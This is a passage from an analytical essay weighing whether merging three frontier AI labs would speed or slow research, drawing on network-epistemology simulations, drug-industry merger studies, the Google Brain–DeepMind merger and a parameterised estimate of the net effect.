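Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes. In a complete network, everyone saw everyone's results, while in a cycle, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The cycle was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. A run of bad luck could discourage everyone in a complete network at once, but in a cycle it discouraged only the researchers nearby, so somebody usually kept testing.

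Zollman (2009) gave peptic ulcers as a real case of scientists agreeing too early. For decades, most doctors dismissed the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established it in work that later won them a Nobel Prize. But Zollman also found that diversity helped only for a time. When researchers started with extreme beliefs and had little access to each other's results, they never gave up the worse option. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, similarly argue that the mechanisms that keep research diverse can harm a community by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Three secretive labs could make this mistake if each kept paying for an approach that the other two had already found useless.

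### Only hard problems show the effect

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one only 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under many other conditions. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage in accuracy was less than 2% when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% there was no measurable advantage.

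Size had a similar effect. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. The cycle's advantage in accuracy was larger when researchers ran fewer trials in each round, because small samples are more often misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options; otherwise it just slows researchers down.

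AI research has problems of both types. A lab can repeat a small experiment many times, and if a method doubles efficiency, few people will misread the results for long. In the models, a merged lab that shares everything does better on problems like this. The risk is greater for methods that researchers can test only in a few expensive training runs, especially if early versions of a new method are no better than the established one. One failed run could then lead 3,000 people in a merged lab to abandon the new method, instead of 1,000 in a separate lab.

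Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model in which researchers sometimes tried the option they believed was worse. In groups of eight, the cycle outperformed the complete network when researchers did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time. A merged lab could therefore share its results freely if it reserved enough of its chips for ideas its leaders doubted. This is probably easier than hiding results from its own staff, although managers may be tempted to use the reserved chips for a favourite project when a rival gets ahead.

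In all these models, researchers choose between two known options and do not invent a third. Rosenstock and colleagues doubted that anyone could say which real communities each model describes. But they mentioned two experiments with people that gave some evidence for an effect like Zollman's, so the effect may not be purely a product of the simulations.

### Copying the best solution so far

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) modelled a more open-ended search. They represented possible solutions as a landscape with many peaks, where higher points were better solutions. People could make small changes to their own solution or copy a better one from someone they were connected to. Networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first, but slower networks found better solutions in the end because people explored more of the landscape before they all copied the same solution.

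Suppose one lab's method scores 60 and can't improve, while another's scores 40 but could eventually reach 100. If the labs merge now and everyone adopts the higher-scoring method, nobody will reach 100. If they merge after the second method passes 60, everyone will adopt the better one. The timing of a merger, or at least of any decision to standardise, may therefore matter as much as whether it happens.

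The rule people follow when copying also matters. The philosopher Jingyi Wu adapted the same model and found that groups did better when members copied any solution better than their own, rather than always the best one. This kept several approaches in use for a while, as long as people didn't copy too often. A merged lab's leaders would probably find this hard to accept, because they would have to let a team choose the second-best method when everyone knows which is currently best.

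*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds to models of copying the possibility that people work out new solutions together. Slow networks still did better when people mostly copied, but highly connected ones did better when people mostly collaborated. Groups in highly connected networks could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. This favours a merger if people from the former labs build new methods together. If they mainly replace two labs' methods with the third's, the slower exchange between separate labs may be better in the long run.

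*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) tested networks of 16 people in a laboratory. People with densely clustered connections gathered more varied information but produced less varied theories. A merged lab might get most of the benefit by pooling its experiment logs immediately and having separate teams interpret them. The evidence comes from people, but 16 volunteers solving a puzzle are very different from three companies.

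### Evidence from contests

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors made everyone try less hard, presumably because each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for problems with little uncertainty, and the better chance of an exceptional solution mattered more for very uncertain ones.

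A simple invented example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose an entrant's score is their effort plus luck, and luck is equally likely to be anything between −r and r. The best luck among n entrants is then, on average:

r(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Going from two entrants to five raises this from r/3 to 2r/3. Suppose the extra competition also lowers everyone's effort by 5 points. The best score then falls by 3 points if r is 6, but rises by 5 if r is 30.

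By analogy, independent labs are most valuable when researchers don't know what kind of method will work, and least valuable when they only have to carry out a known plan well. But the comparison understates the cost of separate labs, because the organiser of a contest usually pays only for the winning entries, whereas somebody has to pay for the staff and chips of every AI lab. A merged lab could also run contests between its own teams, although its managers would have to let the losing teams keep working long enough to find out whether they were right.

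### What secrecy costs

Separate labs cannot divide a problem sensibly if they don't know what the others have tried. The sociologist Robert Merton documented many cases of scientists independently making nearly the same discovery. Discussing his work, Dasgupta and Maskin added that these cases understate the amount of repeated work, because historians rarely hear about failures. The same is true of AI companies. Outsiders easily notice two similar products, but they never find out if three labs each spend a month on a training method that doesn't work.

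Secrecy can protect unusual research. Mandler (2011) argued that scientists who choose the projects with the highest expected value will make too many slight variations on existing work, even though new lines of research would be worth more in the end because they lead to further projects. Less communication can reduce this problem, and so can secretive scientists who like taking risks. A lab that doesn't know exactly how its rivals train their models has fewer chances to make slight variations on their methods.

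The labs don't publish lists of their projects, so outsiders can compare only what they release. Reasoning models are the clearest example. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024, and three other labs followed within about five months. Google released an experimental model in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason at length, in February.

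There are two explanations for this. The other labs may already have been working on similar models, in which case the field had less variety than the number of companies suggests, and a merger would have saved a lot of repeated work. Or they may have reacted quickly to OpenAI's release, in which case the idea spread despite OpenAI's secrecy, and a merger would have had less to pool. Release dates can't show which explanation is right.

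Sometimes the most useful part of a secret is the fact that something works. Dasgupta and Maskin quote historians who thought that by the end of 1947 about 25 organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. OpenAI's release similarly showed its rivals that reasoning models worked. But if Mark Chen's account is right, OpenAI had bet on these models at least nine months before the release, and during that time its rivals had to decide whether to pursue them without knowing that they would work.

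### Pooling the secrets once

If most findings eventually leak, a merger mainly gives the labs a one-time gain. In the earlier example, three labs each make 100 improvements a year, 20 of which all three find, so each lab's rivals find 160 a year that it doesn't. If these all leak after five months, each lab lacks about 67 of them at any time. A merger would provide those 67 at once, which is equivalent to eight months of one lab's own work.

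After that, the advantage stops growing. Without the merger, each lab would still gain 260 different improvements a year, 100 from its own work and 160 from older leaks. The merged lab could gain at most 260 from the same research, but it would get them five months sooner. If poor coordination reduced that to 230, it would fall behind the separate labs after about two years and three months. If the labs had 80 improvements in common instead of 20, each would lack only about 17 of its rivals' improvements, equivalent to about two months of its own work.

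This result depends on secrets eventually leaking. If half of the rivals' unique improvements never leaked, each separate lab would gain only 180 a year, and the merged lab would pull further ahead every year. Practical skill may also spread more slowly than the idea behind a method. A paper can describe an algorithm, but an outsider may still need months to learn which settings make it fail.

A merger would also make it easier to learn from failures, which papers and products rarely reveal. An outsider can often work out that a released model uses a new method, but not which 20 alternatives its developers tried first. The merged lab would have all three labs' records of failed experiments, but its researchers would need to check whether each idea failed because it was bad or because a lab tested it badly. If they treated every recorded failure as final, they would repeat the mistake of Zollman's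 four researchers.

### Copies of the same AI model

Extra AI agents can add less variety than extra people because, as Trammell points out, copies of one model have highly correlated biases.

In the opening example, each agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem, but half the time all copies of a model succeed or fail together. In the other half of cases, the copies succeed or fail independently, so with an enormous number of them, at least one is almost certain to succeed. The total chance of success therefore approaches 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20%, or 60%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above that. If a lab used three different models and their shared biases were independent, all three would fail with a probability of 0.4³, and the chance of success would be about 94%.

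Models from different companies are probably not very independent, since the companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. But a merged lab might still lose variety if it moved all its research to whichever former lab had the strongest model, which would be the natural way to save money. It could avoid this by keeping all three models in use, even if two were somewhat weaker on average.

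Trammell expects the lack of variety among AI researchers to be temporary. Artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so further training could eventually make a group of AI researchers more diverse than a human team of the same size. A single lab could then create much of the variety that now comes from separate companies, if its managers were willing to give chips to agents that disagreed with them.

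## What happened when research organisations merged

Companies have merged whole research departments many times, especially in the drug industry, so their records should show the combined effect of these gains and losses. But it is hard to work out what the companies would have achieved if they had stayed apart, which economists call the counterfactual.

### Finding a fair comparison

Companies often merge because something is going wrong. Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation* cites research showing that large drug companies tend to merge when their patents are about to expire and they have too few new drugs on the way. Their sales and staff would probably have shrunk without the merger, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole decline to it.

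Suppose two companies together file 100 patents a year before they merge and 70 a year three years later. If similar companies that didn't merge went from 100 to 85 over the same period, we would have expected 85 from the merged company too. It files 18% fewer than that, so we attribute a fall of 18% to the merger instead of 30%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

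The answer depends on which companies count as similar. If the comparison group had grown from 100 to 110, the same merger would seem to have caused a 36% reduction. Researchers therefore use matching to choose the group. They often estimate each company's probability of merging from things like its size and research spending, and compare merged companies with independent ones that had a similar probability.

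Matching can't adjust for factors that researchers don't observe, such as a failing research programme that only the managers know about. Ornaghi thought such factors were unlikely to explain much, because research results are hard to predict. Before merging, the companies also spent about the same share of sales on research as companies that didn't merge, and got about as many patents for the money.

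A merger can also affect the rivals that the merged company is compared with. If it cuts patents by 40% at the merged company and 25% at its rivals, the comparison will show a relative fall of only 20%.

### Drug companies that merged

Ornaghi studied 27 mergers among the world's largest drug companies between 1988 and 2004, including Glaxo's with Wellcome and Pfizer's with Warner-Lambert. Drug companies usually apply for a patent when they discover a promising compound, before they test it on people, so patents mostly measure the discovery stage of research. The table shows the difference in annual growth between merged companies and companies that didn't merge.

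| | Research spending | Patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of the merger | −5% | −15% |
| One year later | −4% | +7% |
| Two years later | −6% | −12% |
| Three years later | −7% | −27% |
| Combined effect | −20% | −42% |

The patent figures for the two middle years are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The combined effects come from multiplying the yearly changes, and later summaries of the study give smaller numbers, with one putting the fall in patents at 10% to 20% and another at more than 25%. The published version, *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009), confirmed that merged companies did worse even when compared with companies that were similarly likely to merge.

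*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied 65 drug mergers from 1991 to 2007, combining matching with difference-in-differences. It identified each merged company's rivals from the European Commission's merger reports. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports that patenting fell by more than 40% at the merged companies within four years, and by 25% at their rivals. Another summary reports that patenting at the merged companies fell by 30% and research spending by about 20%.

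These declines are relative to what the two companies would have produced separately. If two companies that file the same number of patents merge and their combined total falls by 30%, the merged company still files 40% more patents than either did before.

The spending cuts make the results harder to apply to AI labs, because the three-lab merger keeps all the people and chips. If patents fall by 30% and spending by 20%, patents per dollar fall by only about 12%. In Ornaghi's data, the yearly changes in patents per dollar add up to a fall of 29%, but this isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Research spending also includes expensive clinical trials, so it is a poor measure of how much discovery work a company does. We therefore know much more about how mergers affected the amount of research than how they affected its efficiency.

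A fall in patents can also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Two competing companies may each patent a similar compound, while a merged company needs only one patent. It may also file less quickly.

### What happens to the inventors

Studies of individual inventors can show whether research slows because people leave or because those who stay produce less. *The influence of corporate acquisitions on the behaviour of key inventors* (Ernst and Vitt, 2000) examined 43 acquisitions and found that many of the acquired companies' most important inventors left. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) lists Kapoor and Lim's 2007 study of semiconductor inventors among several that found productivity fell after acquisitions.

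The largest study, *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* by Ornaghi and Cassi, covers 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. It used European patents to follow inventors from one employer to the next. Among inventors who kept patenting, 27.4% of those at acquired companies changed employers between two patents, compared with 14.3% at other companies. After adjusting for experience, productivity and other differences, Ornaghi and Cassi estimated the increase at 12 to 19 percentage points.

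Inventors at acquired companies were also 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting. The most productive inventors are normally much less likely to stop than others, but after an acquisition they were about as likely to stop as everyone else. The buyers therefore don't seem to have kept the best people and dismissed the rest.

Patents are an imperfect record of careers, because someone who stops patenting may have retired, become a manager or failed to invent anything new. The data also can't show whether an inventor left before or after the deal, so Ornaghi and Cassi don't claim that the acquisitions caused the departures.

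To measure output, the study matched each inventor with two others who had similar records but worked at companies that had not been acquired. It reports total output after three and five years, so the difference between the two totals is the output in years four and five.

| Inventors at acquired companies | Patents in years 1–3 | Matched inventors | Patents in years 4–5 | Matched inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
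| All who stayed | 2.13 | 3.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 2.94 | 3.29 | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| Stayed but didn't work with them | 1.07 | 2.72 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Moved to another employer | 0.75 | 2.71 | 0.76 | 1.01 |

Inventors who stayed produced 30% fewer patents than the similar inventors they were matched with in the first three years after the merger, but only 4% fewer in the next two. Most of the disruption seems to have been temporary, although some of the recovery may be patents that the reorganisation had delayed. AI research moves faster than drug discovery, so a merged AI lab might recover sooner.

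Those who moved did much worse than the people they were matched with. But those people had stayed with the same employer, so the gap includes any harm that changing jobs would do even without an acquisition.

The people who worked with the buyer's inventors had also been more productive before the deal, and anyone who files many patents is more likely to share at least one with a new colleague. Mixing the two groups may help, but the comparison in the table can't prove that it does, or that managers should do it as soon as possible.

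Departures are also a problem outside the drug industry. Ornaghi and Cassi cite two studies of American technology start-ups, which found that people who joined a company through an acquisition were more likely to leave than regular hires, especially if they were senior or highly paid. A merger therefore keeps existing teams together only if their members want to stay. But if the three leading AI labs merged, their researchers would have fewer attractive places to go.

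### Mergers that were followed by more innovation

Some studies find that mergers help innovation. Haucap and Stiebale describe one by Bena and Li that covered many industries and found more innovation after mergers, especially when the companies worked on similar technologies. Another study, of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2003, also found gains, which were larger in the long run. But it didn't separate mergers between competitors from those between, say, a manufacturer and its supplier, which can combine different skills without removing a competitor.

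Al-Chanati (2025) reports in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* that small companies' drug projects were more likely to reach the market when a large company bought them than when another small company did. The proposed explanation is that large companies have the experience and expertise to finish the work. An AI start-up with a good method and few chips might gain in the same way from joining a frontier lab, but three frontier labs already have most of the same resources.

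The disk-drive industry is a closer parallel. The number of manufacturers fell from five to three, and research spending, patents and new products increased at some of the companies involved, though results at others were mixed. So a merger between direct competitors doesn't always reduce innovation, although most studies find that it does.

The evidence on whether mergers work better when the organisations do similar research is also mixed. An earlier version of Ornaghi's paper found that drug company mergers had worse results when the companies' research was more closely related, contrary to Bena and Li. The published version reports only that related research did not lead to better results. This matters because the leading AI labs build very similar products.

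Ornaghi also tested whether the merged companies had learned from each other. If they had, their most important new patents should often have built on both companies' earlier work. But patents that cited both companies' earlier patents were no more important, measured by later citations, than patents that cited neither. This is weak evidence, because a citation shows that two inventions are related but doesn't measure how much the inventors learned.

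### Why output falls

Cancelled projects could explain much of the fall. Haucap and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in fields where both merging companies had been active, which is where we would expect duplicate projects. But Ornaghi and Cassi cite Comanor and Scherer's argument that merged drug companies often stop projects that only look like duplicates.

Managers may also cancel a good project on purpose. Axios' *Study says pharma mergers result in fewer new medicines* (2018) describes a study of more than 60,000 drug projects that found companies were less likely to continue developing drugs they had acquired than their own. The researchers estimated that 5% more drugs would become available each year without "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a possible competitor and stops its work.

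Departures could explain another large part of the fall in patents. Ornaghi and Cassi add the increases in the number of inventors who moved and the number who stopped patenting, and get a total of 20% to 30%, about the same as the fall in patents found in studies of whole companies. But their figures cover only the acquired company's inventors, and the merged company also employs the buyer's. If the buyer was much larger and lost nobody, departures would explain only a small part of the fall.

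Some of the loss comes from people who stay but can't work as they did before. After Glaxo bought Wellcome, it closed Wellcome's main British laboratory, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff. Ornaghi describes how Pharmacia, another drug company, had trouble with its separate American, Swedish and Italian cultures after a merger. *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* proposes that integration most harms inventors who lose status and are no longer central to the organisation. In a merged AI lab, three people who had each led the training of their company's main model might have to share one job.

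None of this explains why patents also fell at rival companies, which hadn't cancelled duplicate projects or reorganised their staff. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Is industry consolidation stifling pharma innovation?* (2016), Stiebale argued that the fall in rivals' patents points to weaker competition. Rivals may also have given up on fields where the merged company was too strong. Ornaghi found that after a merger, other inventors cited a patent less often if both merging companies had built on it, and took this as a sign that competitors were leaving those fields.

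### Rivalry and research effort

Weaker competition can raise or lower the reward for research, depending on whether the companies are level or one is ahead. Suppose a company earns 10 if it is ahead of its only rival and nothing if it is behind. If they are level, each earns 5 when competition is mild but only 2 when it is fierce.

| Reward for an innovation | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
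| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling ahead of an equal rival | 5 | 8 |
| Catching up with a leader | 5 | 2 |

In a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. Companies are often evenly matched when competition is mild, so more competition gives them a stronger reason to try to pull ahead. When competition is fierce, one company is usually ahead, and the other has little to gain from catching up.

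In other economists' models, the curve relating innovation to competition is U-shaped, or rises and then levels off. Haucap and Stiebale conclude that most empirical studies find that competition increases innovation, with exceptions mainly in the United States. Igami and Uetake estimated that in the disk-drive industry, the incentive to innovate rises steeply with the first few competitors and then levels off, and that losing a competitor never increases it. Their simulations supported a rule of thumb that authorities should block mergers once only three companies remain.

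If the leading AI labs are closely matched, the first row of the table matters more, and merging them would give them less reason to hurry. How much less depends on who is left. Going from six serious competitors to four would probably matter less than going from three to one. A foreign competitor could also keep pressure on a national champion.

These models are mostly about how much companies choose to spend on research. A merged lab with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips couldn't cut its spending at first, so weaker rivalry could affect research only by changing how hard people work or which projects the lab chooses. Later, the lab might hire fewer researchers and buy fewer chips than the three labs would have.

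### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest case in AI is Google's merger of two laboratories it already owned. Google started its Brain team in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, but ran them separately. In April 2023 it combined them as Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, one of Brain's founders, became Google's chief scientist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that putting the talent into one team, backed by Google's computing power, would speed up progress.

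DeepMind and Google Brain had been doing similar work before they merged. In the spring of 2022, DeepMind presented a large language model called Chinchilla, and Google presented another, PaLM, which Brain researchers had helped to build. The merged lab, Google DeepMind, released its first Gemini model in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger was announced, and is still one of the leading labs in late 2026.

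This shows that two large AI groups can merge without losing their place at the frontier, but not that the merger made them faster. Google was also responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and had good reason to move people and chips to language models even without a merger. It could also have run Gemini as a joint project between separate groups. As with the drug companies, the merger came when Google's management was already worried.

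Difference-in-differences doesn't help much here because there is only one merger and no good comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much faster from a smaller base and, as in Meta's case, the change may also have affected them. The quality of the new models also depends on chips, data and spending as well as methods.

It is also unclear whether the merger caused departures and friction. Nolan's figures show where people went after leaving DeepMind, but they cover a twelve-month period about three years after the merger and don't show how many would have stayed without it. Some researchers complained that Gemini was displacing open-ended science. The merger may have made this easier, but competition with OpenAI could have had the same effect if DeepMind had stayed separate.

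The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is still a useful case because, unlike the drug mergers, it removed duplicated work without removing much commercial rivalry. Google already owned both groups, and it still faced OpenAI and other competitors afterwards. Google's internal records could show how many experiments both groups had been running, and how long their researchers took to start using the same code. Estimates based on those records would probably still be too favourable for a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because these labs have different owners and would stop competing with each other.

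## An estimate of the net effect of merging three labs

Nobody has merged three competing frontier labs, so any estimate of the net effect has to combine gains and losses that researchers have studied separately. The published debate about whether to have a single AI project mostly leaves out that step.

### The published argument about speed

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asks whether governments should centralise work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Centralising would mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson think either would require substantial US government involvement. Merging three labs is a milder version of the first option.

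Hadshar and Davidson expect pooled computing power to speed up development. They say development could also slow because of more bureaucracy, less innovation from having fewer projects, and a possible Chinese effort to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. They don't quantify these effects and say the net result isn't obvious. In an appendix, they add that rising training costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, since competition might produce enough extra innovation to justify running several. They tentatively conclude that a single project would be bad overall, but their reason is the concentration of power, not speed.

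Some readers were much more confident. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* wrote that centralisation would "massively slow down" progress, and another participant attributed this view to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. When somebody asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme, another participant answered that almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project created an effort instead of merging several. That is slightly too strong, since the US authorities were already comparing ways to make the nuclear material in 1940, but they had no equivalent of three rival companies.

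The same participant thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison. Many groups worked on fusion in the 1960s and learned quickly, but progress became very slow after the field centralised. A critic replied that the early projects lacked the magnets, electronics and manufacturing methods they needed, and that the field probably centralised because fusion was hard. The answer was that supporters of one very large tokamak, a machine that confines hot gas in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, had won most of the government funding for about half a century, which stopped most research on other designs. If so, the loss of independent search badly harmed fusion research. But this is true only if there are better designs that nobody has found.

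Davidson called the comment about slower progress a great point. He said the research note had already listed bureaucracy, but only as a reason why centralising might not increase the American lead over China. The commenter seemed to see a slowdown as an advantage because it would leave more time to make AI safe. Davidson found that position reasonable but didn't favour bureaucracy that makes a project slower and less competent at everything. He didn't estimate how large the slowdown would be.

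Xavier O'Rourke made a different argument in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. He thought that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about things like hiring, debugging and internal tools. When there are several companies, the best-run one can pull ahead, and a single project would probably be managed worse than that company. His gut feeling was that consolidating AI immediately would more likely slow progress than speed it up.

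In the law of motion, the constant θ covers how well an organisation is run. Suppose three labs have equal resources but θ values of 0.8, 1 and 1.25, and λ is 0.5. A merged lab with the middle value would progress 39% faster than the best of the three, and one with the lowest value would still be 11% faster. Moderate differences in management therefore reduce the gain but do not reverse it. O'Rourke also suggested that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make substantially less progress than a well-run one. For that to be true at a λ of 0.5, the well-run organisation's θ would have to be more than 3.2 times as high.

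Hadshar replied that she tentatively agreed centralising was more likely to slow things down. But she hadn't thought deeply about how much more computing power a central project would have, and said she might change her mind if it had a lot more.

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that consolidating American computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. If the project also spent as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, it could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule.

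However, a larger training run doesn't necessarily mean faster research. In the simplified compute formula, four to five times the chips with the same staff would allow only 57% to 69% more experiments. Berg and Ho also caution that such a jump in scale requires preliminary runs to find problems, and these take time no matter how many chips a project has.

### The gain over one separate lab

The calculation is simplest for three equal labs that pool all their people and chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, tripling both inputs triples research effort, and the parallelization exponent then applies to the total. If G is the merged lab's pace divided by the pace of one separate lab, and nothing goes wrong, then:

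G = 3^λ

The break-even loss is the share of the merged lab's output that would have to vanish before it was no faster than one of the original labs:

break-even loss = 1 − 1/G

For example, when λ is 0.5, G is 1.73. One lab's output is then 58% of the merged lab's, so the merged lab could lose 42% of its output before the gain disappeared. The table also includes the simplified compute formula, in which extra staff and extra chips have separate effects.

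| Assumption | Pace compared with one lab | Break-even loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.4 | 1.55 | 36% |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.73 | 42% |
| λ = 0.7 | 2.16 | 54% |
| Compute formula, only staff pooled | 1.32 | 24% |
| Compute formula, staff and chips pooled | 1.88 | 47% |

The last two rows are alternatives to the first three. Multiplying 1.73 by 1.88 would count the same researchers and chips twice.

The figure for pooling only staff doesn't depend much on the exact formula. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay separate from Whitfill and Wu's paper, also gives labour and compute equal weight but makes them slightly harder to substitute for each other, with a ρ of −0.2. Tripling the labour then multiplies output by 1.68. Applying a λ of 0.5 to that result gives 1.30, close to the table's 1.32.

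These break-even losses are large. If each colleague takes 14 seconds of a person's week, as in the earlier example of coordination costs, a researcher in the merged lab gets 22% less done than one in a lab of 1,000. That loss would nearly cancel the gain from pooling only staff, but would leave roughly 40% to 60% of the gain in the other rows.

### What λ has already counted

Subtracting that 22% may be a mistake, though, because λ usually includes some coordination losses already. Suppose the merged lab would be 2.23 times as fast as one lab if coordination took no time, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.73. Losing 22% to coordination reduces the speedup to 1.73, and anyone who measured the result would report a λ of 0.5. Subtracting another 22% would give 1.35, which counts the same loss twice.

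If λ already includes the ordinary drawbacks of size, the only losses left to subtract are those caused by the merger itself. They include the time people spend reconciling three codebases, the researchers who leave because of the merger, weaker competition, and the projects that a single management rejects but at least one of three would have approved. Departures may matter less as AI agents do more of the work because, as Trammell points out, AI models presumably won't be tempted to leave a lab and start a competitor.

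Duplication can cause a similar error, because a λ estimated from a whole field counts repeated work that a merger would prevent.

Nobody knows how much coordination, duplication and serial experiments each contribute to a λ of 0.5. So the safest approach is to choose one value of λ for realistic growth in a single lab, then subtract only the losses that a lab growing to the same size by itself wouldn't have suffered.

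### Separate labs that learn from each other

So far the comparison has been with a lab that learns nothing from its rivals. Now suppose each lab absorbs a share s of the work the other two do. Measured in units of one lab's effort, each separate lab then advances on 1 + 2s units, while the merged lab still has 3. The gain becomes:

G = (3/(1 + 2s))^λ

If s is zero, this is the same as before. If s is 1, the separate labs already act as a single research effort, and the merger adds nothing. With both s and λ at 0.5, the merged lab has 3 units of effort against 2, so it is 1.5^0.5 = 1.22 times as fast. The next table shows the break-even loss in brackets.

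| Share of rivals' work absorbed | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.55 (36%) | 1.73 (42%) | 2.16 (54%) |
| A quarter | 1.32 (24%) | 1.41 (29%) | 1.62 (38%) |
| Half | 1.18 (15%) | 1.22 (18%) | 1.33 (25%) |
| Three quarters | 1.08 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 1.14 (12%) |
| All | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |

When labs absorb half of each other's work, an 18% loss is enough to cancel the gain from merging, compared with 42% when they absorb nothing. One set of drug mergers reduced patents by about 30%, and patents per dollar of research spending by roughly 12%. If labs absorb half of each other's work, a 12% loss would leave the merged lab 8% faster than a separate one, and a 30% loss would leave it 14% slower.

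That comparison is probably too harsh on the merger. The drug figures compare merged companies with what they would have achieved apart, so they already include whatever the companies gained by pooling knowledge. Subtracting them from G counts only the merger's harms in full.

Spillovers especially weaken the case for a merger that pools people but not chips. Suppose researchers from three labs join one organisation that has only one lab's chips, and the other chips go to uses outside AI research. The combined group is 1.32 times as fast as one isolated lab in the simplified compute formula. But three separate labs that each absorb half of the others' work benefit from experiments on all three sets of chips, and each advances 1.49 times as fast as an isolated lab. The merged group would therefore be about 12% slower, even if the merger went perfectly. It would be faster only if the separate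 labs absorbed less than about 31% of each other's work.

Nobody has measured s for frontier labs, and it surely differs between kinds of knowledge. Large ideas such as reasoning models may spread quickly, while practical tricks and the results of failed experiments probably spread much less. An average of 0.5 seems reasonable, but values of 0.25 or 0.75 are hard to rule out.

The formula also ignores how long knowledge takes to spread. If everything eventually leaks, s is 1 in the long run, and the merged lab gains only a one-time lead, which the table doesn't show.

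### Labs of different sizes

Real labs have unequal amounts of compute, so merging three of them would give the largest less than three times what it had alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Adding OpenAI's 1.7 million and about 1 million for Anthropic gives roughly 3.35 million, about twice OpenAI's own total.

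If the labs learned nothing from each other and their research staffs were in the same proportions, merging them at a λ of 0.5 would make research about 1.4 times as fast as at OpenAI and 2.3 times as fast as at xAI. The break-even losses would be about 29% relative to OpenAI and 56% relative to xAI. A merger of unequal labs therefore looks much better when compared with the weakest lab, although a government would normally compare it with the strongest.

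Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, or doubled about every six months. At that rate, the merger would give OpenAI's researchers the extra computing power about half a year sooner than they would otherwise have had it, though the labs' combined computing power could also keep growing.

A lab can also rent another company's chips without a merger. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this give one lab's researchers more chips while both companies stay under separate management, so a fair estimate shouldn't count computing power that a lab would have rented anyway as a benefit of merging.

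### Which input moves the answer most

In the baseline case, three equal labs merge, λ and s are both 0.5, and the merger causes a further loss of 15%. The merged lab then progresses 1.04 times as fast as a separate one. The table changes one input at a time to show how much each assumption matters.

| Input | Range tried | Pace of the merged lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of rivals' work absorbed, s | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.88 to 1.34 |
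| Loss caused by the merger | 30% to none | 0.86 to 1.22 |
| λ | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.00 to 1.13 |
| Largest lab's share of pooled resources | a half to a third | 0.98 to 1.04 |

This estimate is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the 15% loss and the ranges are guesses and the formulas have little data behind them. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which supplied the exponents for the compute formula, bases only some of its parameter values on empirical data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

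The estimate depends most on how much the labs already learn from each other, and next on the loss from the merger. This order depends on the ranges used for each. If s could only be between a quarter and three quarters, the pace would vary from 0.93 to 1.20, and the loss from the merger would matter more than s.

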